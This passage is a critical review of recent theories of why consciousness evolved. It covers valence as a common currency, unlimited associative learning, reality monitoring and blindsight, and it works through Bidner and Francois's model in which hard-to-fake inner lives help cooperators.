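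If Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry are right about these answers, people value experience. That doesn't show that experience affects behaviour, because the offer assumes that you would behave the same way without it. They also write that zombies would have no motivation to do anything, since nothing would matter to them. But a creature that did nothing would not behave as you do now, so it could not be the zombie in the offer.

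Wanting an experience changes what people do, but the desire alone might explain the change. A treasure hunter digs because she wants gold, and she digs just as hard if there is none in the ground. An epiphenomenalist can likewise say that a desire in the brain sends us to the wine shop, and that the taste of the wine has no effect.

They also offer evidence from ordinary life and from the laboratory. People would rather eat than be fed by a drip, even in a hospital, although a drip can restore their nutrients just as well. People parachute off cliffs for the thrill, although it would be safer not to. In a 2009 brain-imaging study, people judged the age of faces, houses and paintings, and their brain activity reflected how much they liked each picture, although nobody had asked them about that.

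The imaging study supports the claim that we automatically evaluate what we see. But the participants consciously saw all the pictures, so we cannot tell whether the brain would have evaluated a picture they did not consciously see. The meal and the parachute jump show that people have goals other than nourishment and safety, but the economic models of evolution showed that such goals can arise in creatures that feel nothing.

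### From signal to target

Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, describe how animals could have come to value experience. An animal cannot observe its own fitness, which depends partly on how many offspring others leave. It needs a more immediate sign of what is good for it, and they propose that feelings evolved to provide one. The unpleasantness of hunger indicates that the body is short of food and pushes the animal to look for some.

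Pain often comes too late to prevent an injury. A hand jerks away from a hot stove before the burning feeling starts. Moncoucy and colleagues think that the pain makes us care about the burn and avoid the next one. They cite people with pain asymbolia, who can detect and locate an injury but do not mind it. These patients do not try to protect themselves from a harmful stimulus or ask for it to stop, even when it could do lasting damage. The condition typically follows damage between the cingulate gyrus and the insular cortex, two brain areas that process emotion.

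Asymbolia is good evidence that detecting an injury is not enough to make a person avoid it. But patients lose the unpleasantness of pain and the motivation together, so their cases do not show that the unpleasantness produces the motivation. An unfelt signal with the same connections might motivate a person just as well.

Moncoucy and colleagues also rely on experiments on reward learning by Lina Skora and others. In a 2023 replication, a hidden shape on a screen indicated whether a gamble was likely to win or lose money. With the original method, people seemed to learn from shapes they had not noticed. The researchers then checked after every trial whether the person had seen the shape. When they excluded the trials on which the person had seen it, they found evidence that no learning took place.

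These results suggest that people must be aware of a cue to learn how to respond to it. Moncoucy and colleagues conjecture that rewards, too, must be felt before they can control complex behaviour. The experiments do not test this, because they hid the shapes but not the winnings. A test would have to compare a reward that people enjoy with an equally effective one that they do not feel.

In the second and more original stage of their account, an animal whose acts are rewarded with pleasure can begin to pursue the pleasure instead of the benefit it used to indicate. Our ancestors used sweetness to find scarce energy, but today people eat sugar until it harms them. Moncoucy and colleagues compare this with Goodhart's law, the principle in economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call consciousness a runaway process that began as an adaptation and then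 partly freed animals from the demands of reproduction.

The same process could have turned a useful curiosity into something closer to Pruss's love of contemplation, if people pursued the pleasure of finding things out far beyond the point where it helped them reproduce.

However, a system can pursue a signal without feeling it. Suppose a robot forager's program earns a point whenever a sensor registers sweetness. If the robot finds a sweetener without calories, it will collect sweetener until its fuel runs out. Moncoucy and colleagues accept that an unconscious system could in principle value signals for their own sake. They answer that when we seek a pleasure, we aim at the feeling and not at stimulating our opioid receptors. This is true of our aims, but an identity theorist can reply that the feeling is the brain process, even if we don't think of it that way.

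They regard unfelt versions of these abilities as merely a logical possibility, which would have required a different evolutionary history from ours. They may be right, but to show it they would need evidence that unfelt signals were unavailable to our ancestors or worked less well. Neither asymbolia nor the learning experiments provides that evidence.

### Pleasure as a common currency

The physiologist Michel Cabanac had earlier proposed that animals use valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant something feels, as a common currency for comparing very different goods and harms.

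*Levels of Valence* describes two of Cabanac's experiments with people. In one, participants walked on a treadmill and rated the discomfort in their chests and in their legs. In another session, they chose the speed for a given slope, or the slope for a given speed, and their choices reflected the sum of their earlier ratings. By that rule, a setting rated 3 for the chest and 5 for the legs is as bad as one rated 6 and 2. In the other experiment, Cabanac paid people to hold a painful position, and he could model how long they lasted by adding the value of the money to the badness of the pain.

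With animals, researchers have to infer the ratings from choices, much as Ramsey inferred utilities. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, describe an experiment by Cabanac and Balasko in which thirsty rats went through a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. The rats drank more when the tunnel was warmer or the drink sweeter. Their intake changed gradually, so Cabanac and Balasko could predict it for new combinations of temperature and sweetness. The sweetener was saccharin, which provides no energy, so the rats were putting up with cold for a taste that no longer indicated food.

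Matilda Gibbons and colleagues found a similar trade-off in bumblebees in 2022. Bees could drink a 40 per cent sugar solution at feeders on a surface heated to 55 °C, or go to unheated feeders with 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent solution. When both kinds offered 40 per cent, the bees overwhelmingly chose the unheated ones. As the unheated feeders became less sweet, more bees chose the heated ones. The bees had to choose a feeder before they felt the heat or tasted the sugar, so they must have relied on what they had learned.

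A utility function would produce exactly these choices. If a bee values each percentage point of sugar at 1 and the heat at −20, it will accept the heat to get 40 per cent sugar instead of 10, because 40 − 20 is more than 10, but not to get 40 instead of 30. As *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* points out, Cabanac's proposal offers an explanation of such choices but does not show that each one involves conscious pleasure.

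An animal can make trade-offs with very few neurons. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302. When a harmful barrier of copper or fructose separates it from a smell that usually indicates food, it is more likely to cross if the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker or it has gone without food for a few hours. Brown and Birch explain that some of these decisions need only three neurons. Two detect the chemicals, and the third adds up their signals for and against going forward. The worm seems to respond to the chemicals directly, without representing the food, the barrier or itself. This is weak evidence of feeling at best, though Brown and Birch do not rule out that the worm feels something.

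Brown and Birch therefore recommend looking at how an animal makes a trade-off. They list seven possible mechanisms, four of which involve feeling. Suppose a forager has to enter a cold cave to reach honey.

| Mechanism | How the forager decides | Felt? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It considers the cold and the sweetness along with everything else it knows | Yes |
| Automatic affective competition | It feels or imagines both, and the stronger feeling wins | Yes |
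| Attention capture | One of the two wins a competition to become conscious, and then drives the act | Yes |
| Affectively learned habit | Earlier pains and pleasures have trained it to enter or stay out | Yes |
| Unconscious capture | An unfelt hunger signal suppresses an unfelt cold signal | No |
| Unconsciously learned habit | An unfelt reward signal has trained it | No |
| Fixed decision rule | It follows an inherited rule, such as entering only on warm days | No |

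Several of these mechanisms may operate in the same animal. Experiments might distinguish some of them, for instance by testing whether bees demand more sugar while sitting on a hot surface than when choosing from memory. But the behaviour alone would not show that the mechanisms in the upper rows had to be felt.

Pain is also an odd currency for comparing options, because it can make people worse at comparing them. It disrupts simple tasks such as telling high tones from low ones or noticing whether a letter matches the one shown two letters earlier. People in pain also take more risks and care more about immediate relief. A perfect Bayesian agent can assign one outcome a utility of −20 and still consider all the others.

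Pain therefore seems to work partly as an interruption. This could be useful to a creature with limited time, which must sometimes stop thinking about something else to deal with an injury. Brown and Birch suggest that in a more primitive kind of decision-making, feelings may push animals to act, and that animals that can't deliberate much may depend on it. Computers also have signals that interrupt one task for a more urgent one, and nobody thinks these signals involve pain.

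### Unlimited associative learning

The evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka and the neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg look for consciousness in the way animals learn. In unlimited associative learning, an animal can learn about new combinations of features and actions, give them positive or negative value, and build on what it has already learned.

Suppose that red berries with smooth leaves and black berries with jagged leaves are poisonous, while the other two combinations are safe. If all four combinations are equally common, half the berries of each colour are poisonous, and so are half of those with each leaf shape. A forager can therefore avoid the poisonous berries only if it learns about colour and leaf shape together. It might then learn that a certain bird's call comes from bushes with a safe combination, and start following the call.

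Jablonka and Ginsburg think that this ability requires many things we associate with consciousness, including selective attention, memory, a way to combine information from different senses, and a system for evaluating outcomes. They treat it as a marker that a lineage has become conscious. All vertebrates seem to have it, as do some arthropods and the group of molluscs that includes octopuses. They think it first appeared in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago.

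This casts some doubt on Pruss's comparison with a spam filter. A simple filter scores each word separately, so it would never learn which berries were poisonous, however many it examined. But a filter that kept a separate count for each combination would learn it easily, and a perfect Bayesian agent already has a probability for every combination. We have no more reason to think the second filter feels anything than to think the first does. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry, who are sympathetic to the theory, also doubt that this kind of learning requires experience.

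Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, use the theory to explain what consciousness changed in evolution. They propose a new category, mental selection, in which animals choose things according to how they perceive and evaluate them. A predator that recognises its prey by a learned pattern eats the insects it notices, so insects that blend in with the bark leave more offspring. Similarly, animals that choose mates for their displays favour more elaborate ones. Fitch and colleagues place mental selection between mindless natural selection and the deliberate breeding of plants and animals.

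The choices of predators and mates clearly shape other organisms. But the effect on insects is the same whether a predator experiences their pattern or merely detects it. A robot bird with a camera and a good learning program would also catch the conspicuous insects, and later generations would become better camouflaged. Mental selection explains how a mind with such abilities can alter evolution, but leaves open whether that mind has to be conscious.

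### Seeing further ahead

The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and the philosopher Matthias Michel have a proposal about vision only. They argue that conscious vision is too slow to guide fast movements, because what we see can change how we experience an event up to about 400 milliseconds earlier. They think conscious vision helps with planning instead, and that planning became much more useful when vertebrates moved onto land, where they could see further than in water.

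Prey that see a predator from farther away have more time to choose an escape. If a predator approaches at, say, 10 metres a second and its prey first sees it 2 metres away, the prey has a fifth of a second to react. A reflex may save it, but it has no time to plan. If the prey first sees the predator 100 metres away, it has 10 seconds, long enough to compare climbing a tree with hiding in a burrow.

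An animal that plans has to imagine things that are not there, and it could die if it mistook an imagined burrow for a real one. It therefore needs some way to distinguish what it imagines from what it sees. Fleming and Michel call this reality monitoring and think that consciousness emerged with it.

In June 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published more than thirty commentaries on this hypothesis. Some commentators questioned whether consciousness is as slow as the hypothesis requires. Others argued that fish see further than one might think, that short sight could make conscious perception more likely rather than less, or that a theory of how consciousness began should consider smell before vision. One commentary objected that the hypothesis leaves out experience itself, and suggested that consciousness evolved so that animals could give subjective value to what they sense and care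 about it.

That complaint is fair, because a chess program evaluates millions of hypothetical positions without mixing any of them up with the position on the board. It simply stores them separately. Reality monitoring is a problem for a brain that uses some of the same circuits to see and to imagine. This explains why such a brain would label its images, but not why those labelled "real" should come with experience.

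### What people lose in blindsight

Blindsight comes closer to the relevant comparison, in which the same person uses vision with and without experience. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry describe TN, a man blinded by damage to the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported in 2008 that he could walk down a long corridor and avoid obstacles. He still needed a guide in everyday life, even after learning that he could do this. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry infer that without visual experience he lacked the willingness to find his own way.

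A simpler explanation is caution. Someone who cannot tell when his hidden ability is working would be unwise to rely on it in traffic.

In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey found a way to measure this kind of reluctance. Their participant, GY, had blindsight in half of his visual field. On each of 200 trials, he said whether a pattern had appeared there and then bet a small or a large sum on his answer. He was right about 70 per cent of the time, but bet the large sum on only about half of his correct answers.

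If a bet wins or loses the amount staked, someone who is right 70 per cent of the time should always bet the larger sum. With stakes of 1 and 2, the small bet is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average and the large one 0.8. The information in GY's brain guided his answers but had much less influence on his bets. A perfect Bayesian agent could not behave like this, because it uses the same probabilities to answer and to bet.

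One objection is that GY may have bet small because he disliked losing. If a loss felt more than 7/3 times as bad as an equal win felt good, the small bet would be the better choice when he had a 70 per cent chance of being right. He might also have been less confident than his results justified. In either case, the experiment measures how he used his visual information, and only indirectly whether he experienced anything.

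Block's older objection also applies. GY and TN have lost both visual experience and much of their access to visual information, so the trouble may come from the loss of access alone. Block has since suggested that experience may come first and may cause the brain to make information widely available. Moncoucy and colleagues quote this suggestion with approval and cite experiments in which conscious experience seemed to determine how people paid attention to an image. Even if experience does play this role in human brains, it would not follow that an unfelt trigger could never do the same in another kind of brain.

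*Phenomenal consciousness*, by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, treats the purpose of experience as an open question and quotes Jerry Fodor's remark that consciousness seems to be "among the chronically unemployed". Humphrey, like Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry, answers that experience makes things matter to us.

### Would an unfeeling planner stall?

One argument for the claim that nothing matters without feeling concerns planning. A planner can predict what will happen if it hunts or rests, but it also needs a reason to prefer one future to the other. It should hunt because the body needs food, and the body needs food to stay alive, but this doesn't explain why the planner should care about staying alive. A report that water reserves are at 3 per cent, or a list of weights, will not move it to act unless it already cares about them. The argument concludes that evolution had to give the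 planner signals that compel it directly, such as pain and pleasure, because otherwise it would have been unable to choose.

A perfect Bayesian agent is a planner of this sort, and it can still act. Its utility function determines what it does without it needing a reason why utility matters.

The regress arises only if we treat the utility function as a statement that the planner must find a reason to accept. Lewis Carroll described a similar problem for logic in 1895. His tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but demands a further premise saying that the conclusion follows from them, then another saying that it follows from those, and so on for ever. Reasoners avoid this by drawing the conclusion at some point without another premise, and a planner can likewise act on its utility function without another reason.

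The defender of feeling can plausibly reply that evolution could not have installed a single utility function, because it had to work with the drives animals already had. Something has to settle conflicts between hunger and fear, and a higher goal that ranked the two would seem to need its own support. But the worm settles such conflicts by adding signals in a single neuron, without any higher goal.

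Pain also doesn't stop the regress just by being felt. A person with asymbolia feels something and recognises it as pain, but does not care. Ordinary pain moves us because it is connected to the systems that control our attention and choices. An unfelt signal with equally strong connections would have moved the planner too, whatever gives those connections their force in us.

The argument works better as an explanation of why our basic motives resist reasoning. A clever planner that could reason itself out of hunger would not live long, so we should expect evolution to have put some values beyond the planner's control. Hunger and severe pain roughly fit this description.

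### Harnad's objection and the editors' answer

Several of these proposals appeared in a November 2025 issue of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* on the evolutionary functions of consciousness. Stevan Harnad responded within days in *Pondering “consciousness”*, a blog post he wrote with ChatGPT. He says the contributors explain what organisms can do but not why doing it feels like anything.

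Harnad distinguishes the other minds problem, which is how to find out which creatures feel, from the hard problem, which is how and why animals feel what they detect instead of just reacting to it. Researchers can make progress on the first by studying what animals detect and how they react. He argues that the contributors offer answers to the first problem as if they were answers to the second. In his view, Jablonka and Ginsburg identify a threshold in behaviour and assume that feeling comes with it, and Moncoucy and colleagues take for granted that the signals animals use to evaluate things are felt.

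The issue's editors had anticipated part of this, arguing that a function only experience could perform would rule out zombies. Fitch and colleagues admit that this may seem to beg the question against those who think zombies are possible, since the zombie thought experiment is meant to show that experience and behaviour are independent. They answer that it is too soon to give up. People once thought no material process could explain life, until biologists explained it as a collection of processes, and Fitch and colleagues bet that consciousness will turn out the same way.

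The comparison with life is encouraging, but it does not answer Harnad's point. Growth, reproduction and metabolism are things organisms do, so explaining how organisms do them explains most of what people found mysterious about life. Feeling does not obviously consist in doing anything, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

Fitch and colleagues also recommend Daniel Dennett's question of what happens next once something has become conscious. Researchers can investigate this without solving the hard problem. If people can learn from a shape only when they are aware of it, then awareness, or something that reliably accompanies it, affects learning. Harnad can accept such a result and still ask why the process is felt. He is right that the issue leaves the hard problem unsolved, but its findings about the effects of consciousness still have value.

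### How much evolution can tell us

Even a convincing account of how feeling helps animals survive would not show that natural selection favoured it. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, notes that a trait may also be a by-product, an accident, or something that evolved for one purpose and later acquired another. Sometimes there is good reason to presume that a trait is an adaptation, for example when it is complex or takes a lot of energy to maintain. But Mikhalevich thinks we do not yet have independent evidence that consciousness is complex or takes a lot of energy. Our own experience may seem complex to us because we value it so highly.

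The theories based on valence illustrate another difficulty, which is telling whether selection favoured feeling itself or only something that came with it. Suppose selection favoured animals that could rate their options as good or bad, and these ratings were also felt. Selection favoured the feeling too if it and the rating are parts of one trait, but if they are separate traits, the feeling may be just a by-product, as the weight of a polar bear's coat is a by-product of its warmth. Mikhalevich argues that the answer depends on how valence and consciousness are related and on how biologists should divide organisms into traits, and neither is settled.

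Comparing species normally helps biologists work out when a trait appeared and what changed when it did. They can see feathers in fossils and living birds, for example, and have learned that some dinosaurs had feathers before any could fly. They cannot do the same for consciousness because they have no agreed test for it and cannot say with confidence which of our relatives have it.

For this reason de Weerd and Dung want consciousness science to rely mainly on experiments and observations with people and other living animals. They say evolutionary reasoning may suggest hypotheses and help in other ways, but deny that it can be the foundation for accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. One obvious experiment would test whether people trade off pain against reward just as well when they do not consciously feel the pain. Brown and Birch are unsure whether anyone has tried it, because there is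 no reliable way to separate conscious from unconscious feelings, and some researchers doubt that unconscious feelings exist.

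## 2025: a model in which consciousness helps cooperators find each other

In *Why Are We Conscious?*, the economists Bidner and Francois (2025) say they think experience became useful because people tell one another how things feel. What people say about having cheated a friend is a clue to whether they would do it again, and those who felt nothing have to work out what to say. Bidner and Francois grant that experience does nothing for an animal making decisions alone, since the brain could produce the same decisions without it. Most researchers who think experience is useful look instead for something it does for the animal that has it.

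Gauthier and Frank had argued that trustworthy people do well if others can recognise them, but cheats will copy any sign that is easy to copy. *The Evolution of Consciousness*, a less technical essay by Bidner and Francois, illustrates the problem with Richard Dawkins's thought experiment. If every cooperator had a green beard, cooperators could find one another, but only until some cheats grew green beards too. A peacock's tail is a more reliable sign because a weak bird cannot support a heavy one. Bidner and Francois think a rich inner life is similarly hard to fake. A cooperator can describe her own, whereas a cheat has to learn the description, which takes longer the richer the inner life is.

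### Experience as a label

In the model, everyone inherits two traits. One is an economic type, which is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a non-cooperator, or cheat. The other is a consciousness type, q, which is the number of different experiences a person can have. Every situation puts the brain into a state that produces the person's behaviour, and the brain labels that state with a number from 0 to q, where 0 means no experience. Someone whose q is 0 therefore feels nothing, while someone whose q is 1 has a single experience that accompanies only some brain states.

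A person's inner life is the pattern of these labels across all the situations they might meet. Cooperators and cheats behave differently in at least some situations, so their brain states differ, and their labels can differ too. In one example from the paper, a cooperator sees red when somebody cheats her or another person, while a cheat sees red only when he is the victim.

A persona is the inner life that someone presents to others, whether or not it is their own. The mimicry cost is what a cheat loses by learning and acting out a cooperator's inner life. The biological cost is what anyone loses by having a brain that produces experiences. Both costs rise with q.

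The brain state causes both the behaviour and the experience, so the experience does not cause the behaviour it accompanies. On this point Bidner and Francois agree with Huxley. But selection can favour experience only if experience affects something, and in the model it gives people something to report.

### How people pair up and types evolve

People work in pairs, and their payoffs depend on both partners' economic types. As in Gauthier's game, everyone gains from having a cooperative partner, and everyone gains from cheating, whatever the partner's type. People pair at random with others who present the same persona. Alger and Weibull took the tendency of like to meet like as given, whereas here it depends on how many cheats find it worthwhile to lie. Cooperators have no reason to pretend, but a cheat compares the mimicry cost with what a cooperative partner would add to his payoff, multiplied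 by the chance of getting one.

Selection works on both traits. At each level of q, the more successful economic type spreads until the two types do equally well or one dies out. Bidner and Francois then compare the levels, assuming that evolution starts at level 0 and climbs one level at a time. It therefore stops at the first level that does at least as well as the next, even if a higher one would do better. At level 0 nobody can show that they are a cooperator, so the cheats exploit the cooperators until no cooperators are left.

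### When an inner life becomes richer

Bidner and Francois prove that q can rise above 1 only if two conditions hold. The payoff of a person of economic type a whose partner is of type b is u(a, b). From having a cooperative partner instead of a cheat, a cheat gains δ₀ = u(0,1) − u(0,0) and a cooperator gains δ₁ = u(1,1) − u(1,0).

One condition is that δ₀ is larger than δ₁, meaning that a cooperative partner is worth more to a cheat than to a cooperator. As cooperators become common, cheats then benefit more than cooperators, which can keep both types in the population. Without this condition, one type dies out at level 1. If the cheats die out, all remaining partners are cooperators, so a richer inner life would add a burden without any benefit. If the cooperators die out, there are none left to find. Gauthier's payoffs don't meet this condition, because a cooperative partner is worth 2/3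 to either type.

The other condition concerns κ₀, the cost of mimicking the simplest inner life. With ψ₀ as the biological cost of having that inner life, the condition is

(u(0,0) − u(1,0)) × δ₀/δ₁ + ψ₀ × (δ₀ − δ₁)/δ₁ < κ₀ < u(0,1) − u(1,1)

If mimicry is too easy, fakers are so common that cooperators gain too little to offset the burden of having experiences. If it is too hard, fakers die out at level 1, and selection does not favour anything richer.

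The right-hand side also limits how far q can rise. The mimicry cost grows with q, and once it reaches u(0,1) − u(1,1), cheats die out and further experiences bring no better partners. At that point q would stop rising even if consciousness used no energy. However, Bidner and Francois prove that evolution can reach any level of q under some choice of costs. The model is therefore compatible with experience as rich as ours, but equally compatible with much simpler experience.

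### A raid on a beehive

Suppose two people raid a beehive, and each can either face the bees or hang back. They get 6 each if both face the bees and 3 each if both hang back. If only one faces the bees, that person gets 2 and the other gets 10. A cooperative partner is worth more to a cheat (10 − 3 = 7) than to a cooperator (6 − 2 = 4), so the payoffs meet the first condition.

Suppose the simplest inner life has a mimicry cost κ₀ of 2.5 and a biological cost of 0.5, and each further experience adds 0.5 to the mimicry cost and 0.2 to the biological cost. The lower limit on κ₀ is 1 × 7/4 + 0.5 × 3/4 = 2.125, and the upper limit is 10 − 6 = 4. Since 2.5 lies between them, both conditions hold.

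At level 1, if p is the chance of getting a cooperative partner, a cooperator's expected payoff is 2 + 4p and a faker's is 3 + 7p − 2.5. Both equal 4 when p is 1/2. People without experience get 3, so the gain from experience is 1, or 0.5 after subtracting the biological cost.

The paper's fourth proposition gives the gain at any level, before the biological cost, as

gain = δ₁/(δ₀ − δ₁) × [mimicry cost − (u(0,0) − u(1,0)) × δ₀/δ₁]

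except that it is never less than 0 or more than u(1,1) − u(0,0), the whole benefit of cooperation. For the beehive this is 4/3 × (mimicry cost − 1.75), up to a maximum of 3.

| q | Mimicry cost | Share of cooperators | Gain | Biological cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5/6 | 2.33 | 0.9 | 1.43 |
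| 4 | 4.0 | 1 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Evolution stops at level 4. A faker at that level would get 10 − 4 = 6, no more than an honest cooperator, and a fifth experience would use energy without getting anyone better partners.

Consciousness can evolve in this model only if the first step brings a net gain. If the simplest inner life cost 2 to mimic instead of 2.5, the gain at level 1 would be 0.33, less than the biological cost of 0.5. Evolution would then never leave level 0, even though level 4 would bring a net gain of 1.23.

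The table also shows that, for most of the climb, inner lives help cooperators by making cheating less rewarding rather than by helping them find partners. Once levels 1 to 3 have settled, every cheat fakes, so everyone at a given level presents the same persona and it doesn't distinguish cooperators from cheats. A cooperator at level 1 then meets another cooperator half the time, as often as she would by chance. She still does better than at level 0 because faking lowers cheats' payoffs enough to keep their numbers down. The persona separates the types only while cooperators are rare, which at level 1 means less than about 36 per cent of the population, because some cheats then don't find faking worthwhile.

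The comparison between levels assumes that the mix of types at each level settles before the levels compete. At level 4 no cheats are left, so a small group of cooperators born without conscious experience could pair with one another, save 1.1 and do better than everyone else until cheats appeared among them. A population might therefore lose conscious experience and later regain it, instead of staying at level 4.

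### Predictions

Bidner and Francois say their theory, unlike most others, predicts what experience should be like. It should be private. If others could see a cooperator's inner life, they would know her type without her saying anything, and nobody could fake being a cooperator. Experience should also differ between cooperators and cheats in some situations, because otherwise reports of it would be useless.

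The paper links other features of consciousness to the model more tentatively. People seem to be conscious of one thing at a time, although the brain does many things at once. Speech also conveys one thing at a time, so a second stream of experience would add little to what a person could tell others. Nobody can fully describe what red looks like, but a cooperator only has to say that two situations give her the same experience. People can also imagine how they would feel in situations they have never been in, which gives them more situations to compare.

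These predictions support the theory less than they seem to. The model assumes that nobody can observe another person's inner life, so it does not independently explain privacy. Many processes that nobody feels, such as the regulation of salt in the blood, are also private. The features were all well known before the theory, so they cannot test it as a surprising new observation would.

Much of experience also has nothing to do with character, since a cheat sees a sunset much as a cooperator does. Bidner and Francois answer that people need a shared background to be sure they are discussing the same situation. To compare their feelings about a theft, for example, they must first agree on what a theft is. This explains why people should perceive and classify things alike, but not why they must be conscious to do so, since two robots with similar cameras could also agree that someone had taken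 the honey.

### The evidence so far

Most of the evidence that Bidner and Francois offer supports the model's assumptions. In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand reported that people who cooperate in one setting tend to do so in others, and that this tendency is stable over time. Thomas Baumgartner and colleagues found in 2013 that resting activity in the anterior insula, a brain area involved in emotion and the sense of the body, predicted how readily people deceived others. Cheating was also related to how prone people said they were to negative emotions.

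The evidence that faking is stressful is weaker. James Gross and Robert Levenson found in 1997 that hiding emotions increases physiological arousal, but hiding a feeling is different from describing one you have never had. Bidner and Francois cite two other papers as evidence that false reports cause distress. The papers' titles concern the structure of mood and the motivation of learners, so the papers are worth checking before relying on the claim.

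None of these studies tests whether richer feelings make a cooperator harder to imitate. Frank's experiment showed that half an hour's conversation helps strangers predict one another's choices, but not whether talk about feelings was the reason. Researchers could ask honest people and habitual cheats to describe how cheating feels, and see whether judges spot the cheats more easily when the descriptions must be more detailed.

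### Whether the labels have to be felt

The equations include labels, costs and payoffs, but not feeling. Bidner and Francois write that in these equations "an experience is merely a label", and a robot could label its internal states without feeling anything. Suppose it kept the labels private and reported them when asked, and robots with less cooperative programs needed time to learn to give the same reports. If the costs were the same as in the beehive example, selection would again stop at q = 4. The model therefore needs labels that are private, are related to character and take time or effort to copy, but the labels don't have to be felt. Bidner and Francois think that evolving AI systems could become conscious if they faced social dilemmas and had costs in the right range, but the model supports only the claim that such systems could evolve private labels.

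Harnad's objection to other theories thus applies to this one. Bidner and Francois admit that they leave much of the hard problem untouched and have not proved that social dilemmas require consciousness. They claim to have shown when something that closely resembles it would evolve. But they hold rival theories to a higher standard, rejecting global workspace theory as an explanation of experience because spreading information through the brain might be useful without being felt. *Arguments supporting an adaptive value of conscious processing* similarly holds that an answer to epiphenomenalism must identify functions that only conscious processing can perform. It is not obvious that reporting a private label requires conscious processing.

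Their argument against other theories creates another difficulty for their own. If the brain could produce any useful behaviour without the feeling, as they argue, it could also produce a description of guilt without any guilt. Interalia Magazine's *A social evolutionary purpose for consciousness* accepts this conclusion in another social theory, in which awareness causes nothing and only accompanies what the brain produces for communication. Natural selection would then favour the reports, and the feelings would be a by-product.

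A cooperator without feelings could also describe what she would do if she found a purse or broke a neighbour's pot, and a cheat would have to learn those answers too. The model rules this out by assuming that people at level 0 have nothing to report.

The model favours real inner lives over imitations only because Bidner and Francois also assume, in a footnote, that mimicking a richer inner life reduces the payoff at least as much as having one. At level 4 of the beehive example, a conscious cooperator gets 6 − 1.1 = 4.9. If an unfeeling cooperator could learn to talk like the others and lose only 0.5, she would get 5.5, and her descendants would replace them.

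It is not clear that feelings would be harder to fake. Cooperators have to describe their feelings to attract partners, and anyone can listen, so a cheat can learn a convincing story and reuse it. If learning the story lowers his payoff by 2.5 and he exploits ten partners in turn, he loses only 0.25 per partner. Cooperators die out when that loss is below 1.75, so faking has to lower the cheat's payoff substantially each time, perhaps because keeping up the act is stressful.

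This also means that the benefit of an inner life depends on other people's cognitive limits. Given enough examples, perfect Bayesian agents could work out without effort how a cooperator would describe her feelings, so such descriptions would not protect cooperators among them. On this theory, consciousness evolved because our ancestors lived among others who could not easily work out what a cooperator would say.

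### Animals without partners

Bidner and Francois conclude that a species can be conscious only if its members cooperate with non-relatives, and probably only if they also have fairly sophisticated communication. Because insects that cooperate do so with close relatives, they doubt that insects are conscious, and they think humans may be the only conscious species. If insects are not conscious, the bumblebees that accepted heat in return for sweeter food did not feel the heat or experience the sweetness.

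Bidner and Francois's model does not justify their claim that consciousness is "definitely not present" without cooperation beyond the family. It gives experience a biological disadvantage and no benefit apart from partner choice, so experience disappears when partner choice does. If pain also helped an animal look after an injury, or was a harmless by-product of some other useful brain process, solitary animals could feel it.

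Andrews and Miller (2025), in *The Social Origins of Consciousness*, propose that consciousness had a social origin that did not require language. They place it in the Cambrian period, when animals began to move faster and behave more flexibly. Group members became harder to predict, and an animal that felt bad when separated from the others would have paid attention to them and stayed close. But an unfelt signal might also have kept the group together. Andrews and Miller do not think a species that became truly solitary would lose consciousness, because feelings would by then have acquired other uses. They add that some octopuses, usually considered solitary, have a form of social life.

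Newen and Montemayor give social life a smaller role in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, which appeared in the journal issue that Harnad criticised. They describe three types of consciousness with different functions. Basic arousal, which includes pain and may not need the cerebral cortex, alarms an animal when its survival is at risk. General alertness lets the animal concentrate on one thing among several and learn more flexibly. Reflexive consciousness is awareness of one's own or another's beliefs, desires and emotions, and helps with long-term planning and managing one's reputation.

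They illustrate these functions with a person holding a very hot plate. The pain makes her want to let go. She may hold on to avoid burning someone or losing her job, which requires general alertness. Or she may hold on so that others will admire how much pain she can stand, which requires reflexive consciousness.

A solitary animal could feel the pain, since basic arousal requires no partners. Newen and Montemayor also argue that reflexive consciousness is general alertness directed at states of mind, rather than a new kind of experience. If so, living with others would help to explain why people examine and discuss their feelings, which is part of the reflection Pruss asked about, but it would not explain why they have feelings at all.

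Bidner and Francois's model may work better if our ancestors already felt pain and fear for other reasons. Partner choice would then not have to explain how experience began, and the difficulty of faking feelings could help explain why human feelings became so varied. But Bidner and Francois would have to give up their claim about solitary species.

Newen and Montemayor set epiphenomenalism aside at the outset. Like Moncoucy and colleagues, they think pain makes people look after an injury, but this leaves open whether an unfelt signal could do the same. Managing a reputation doesn't obviously require feeling either. A perfect Bayesian agent would also hold on to the plate if it valued the admiration more than avoiding damage to its hand.
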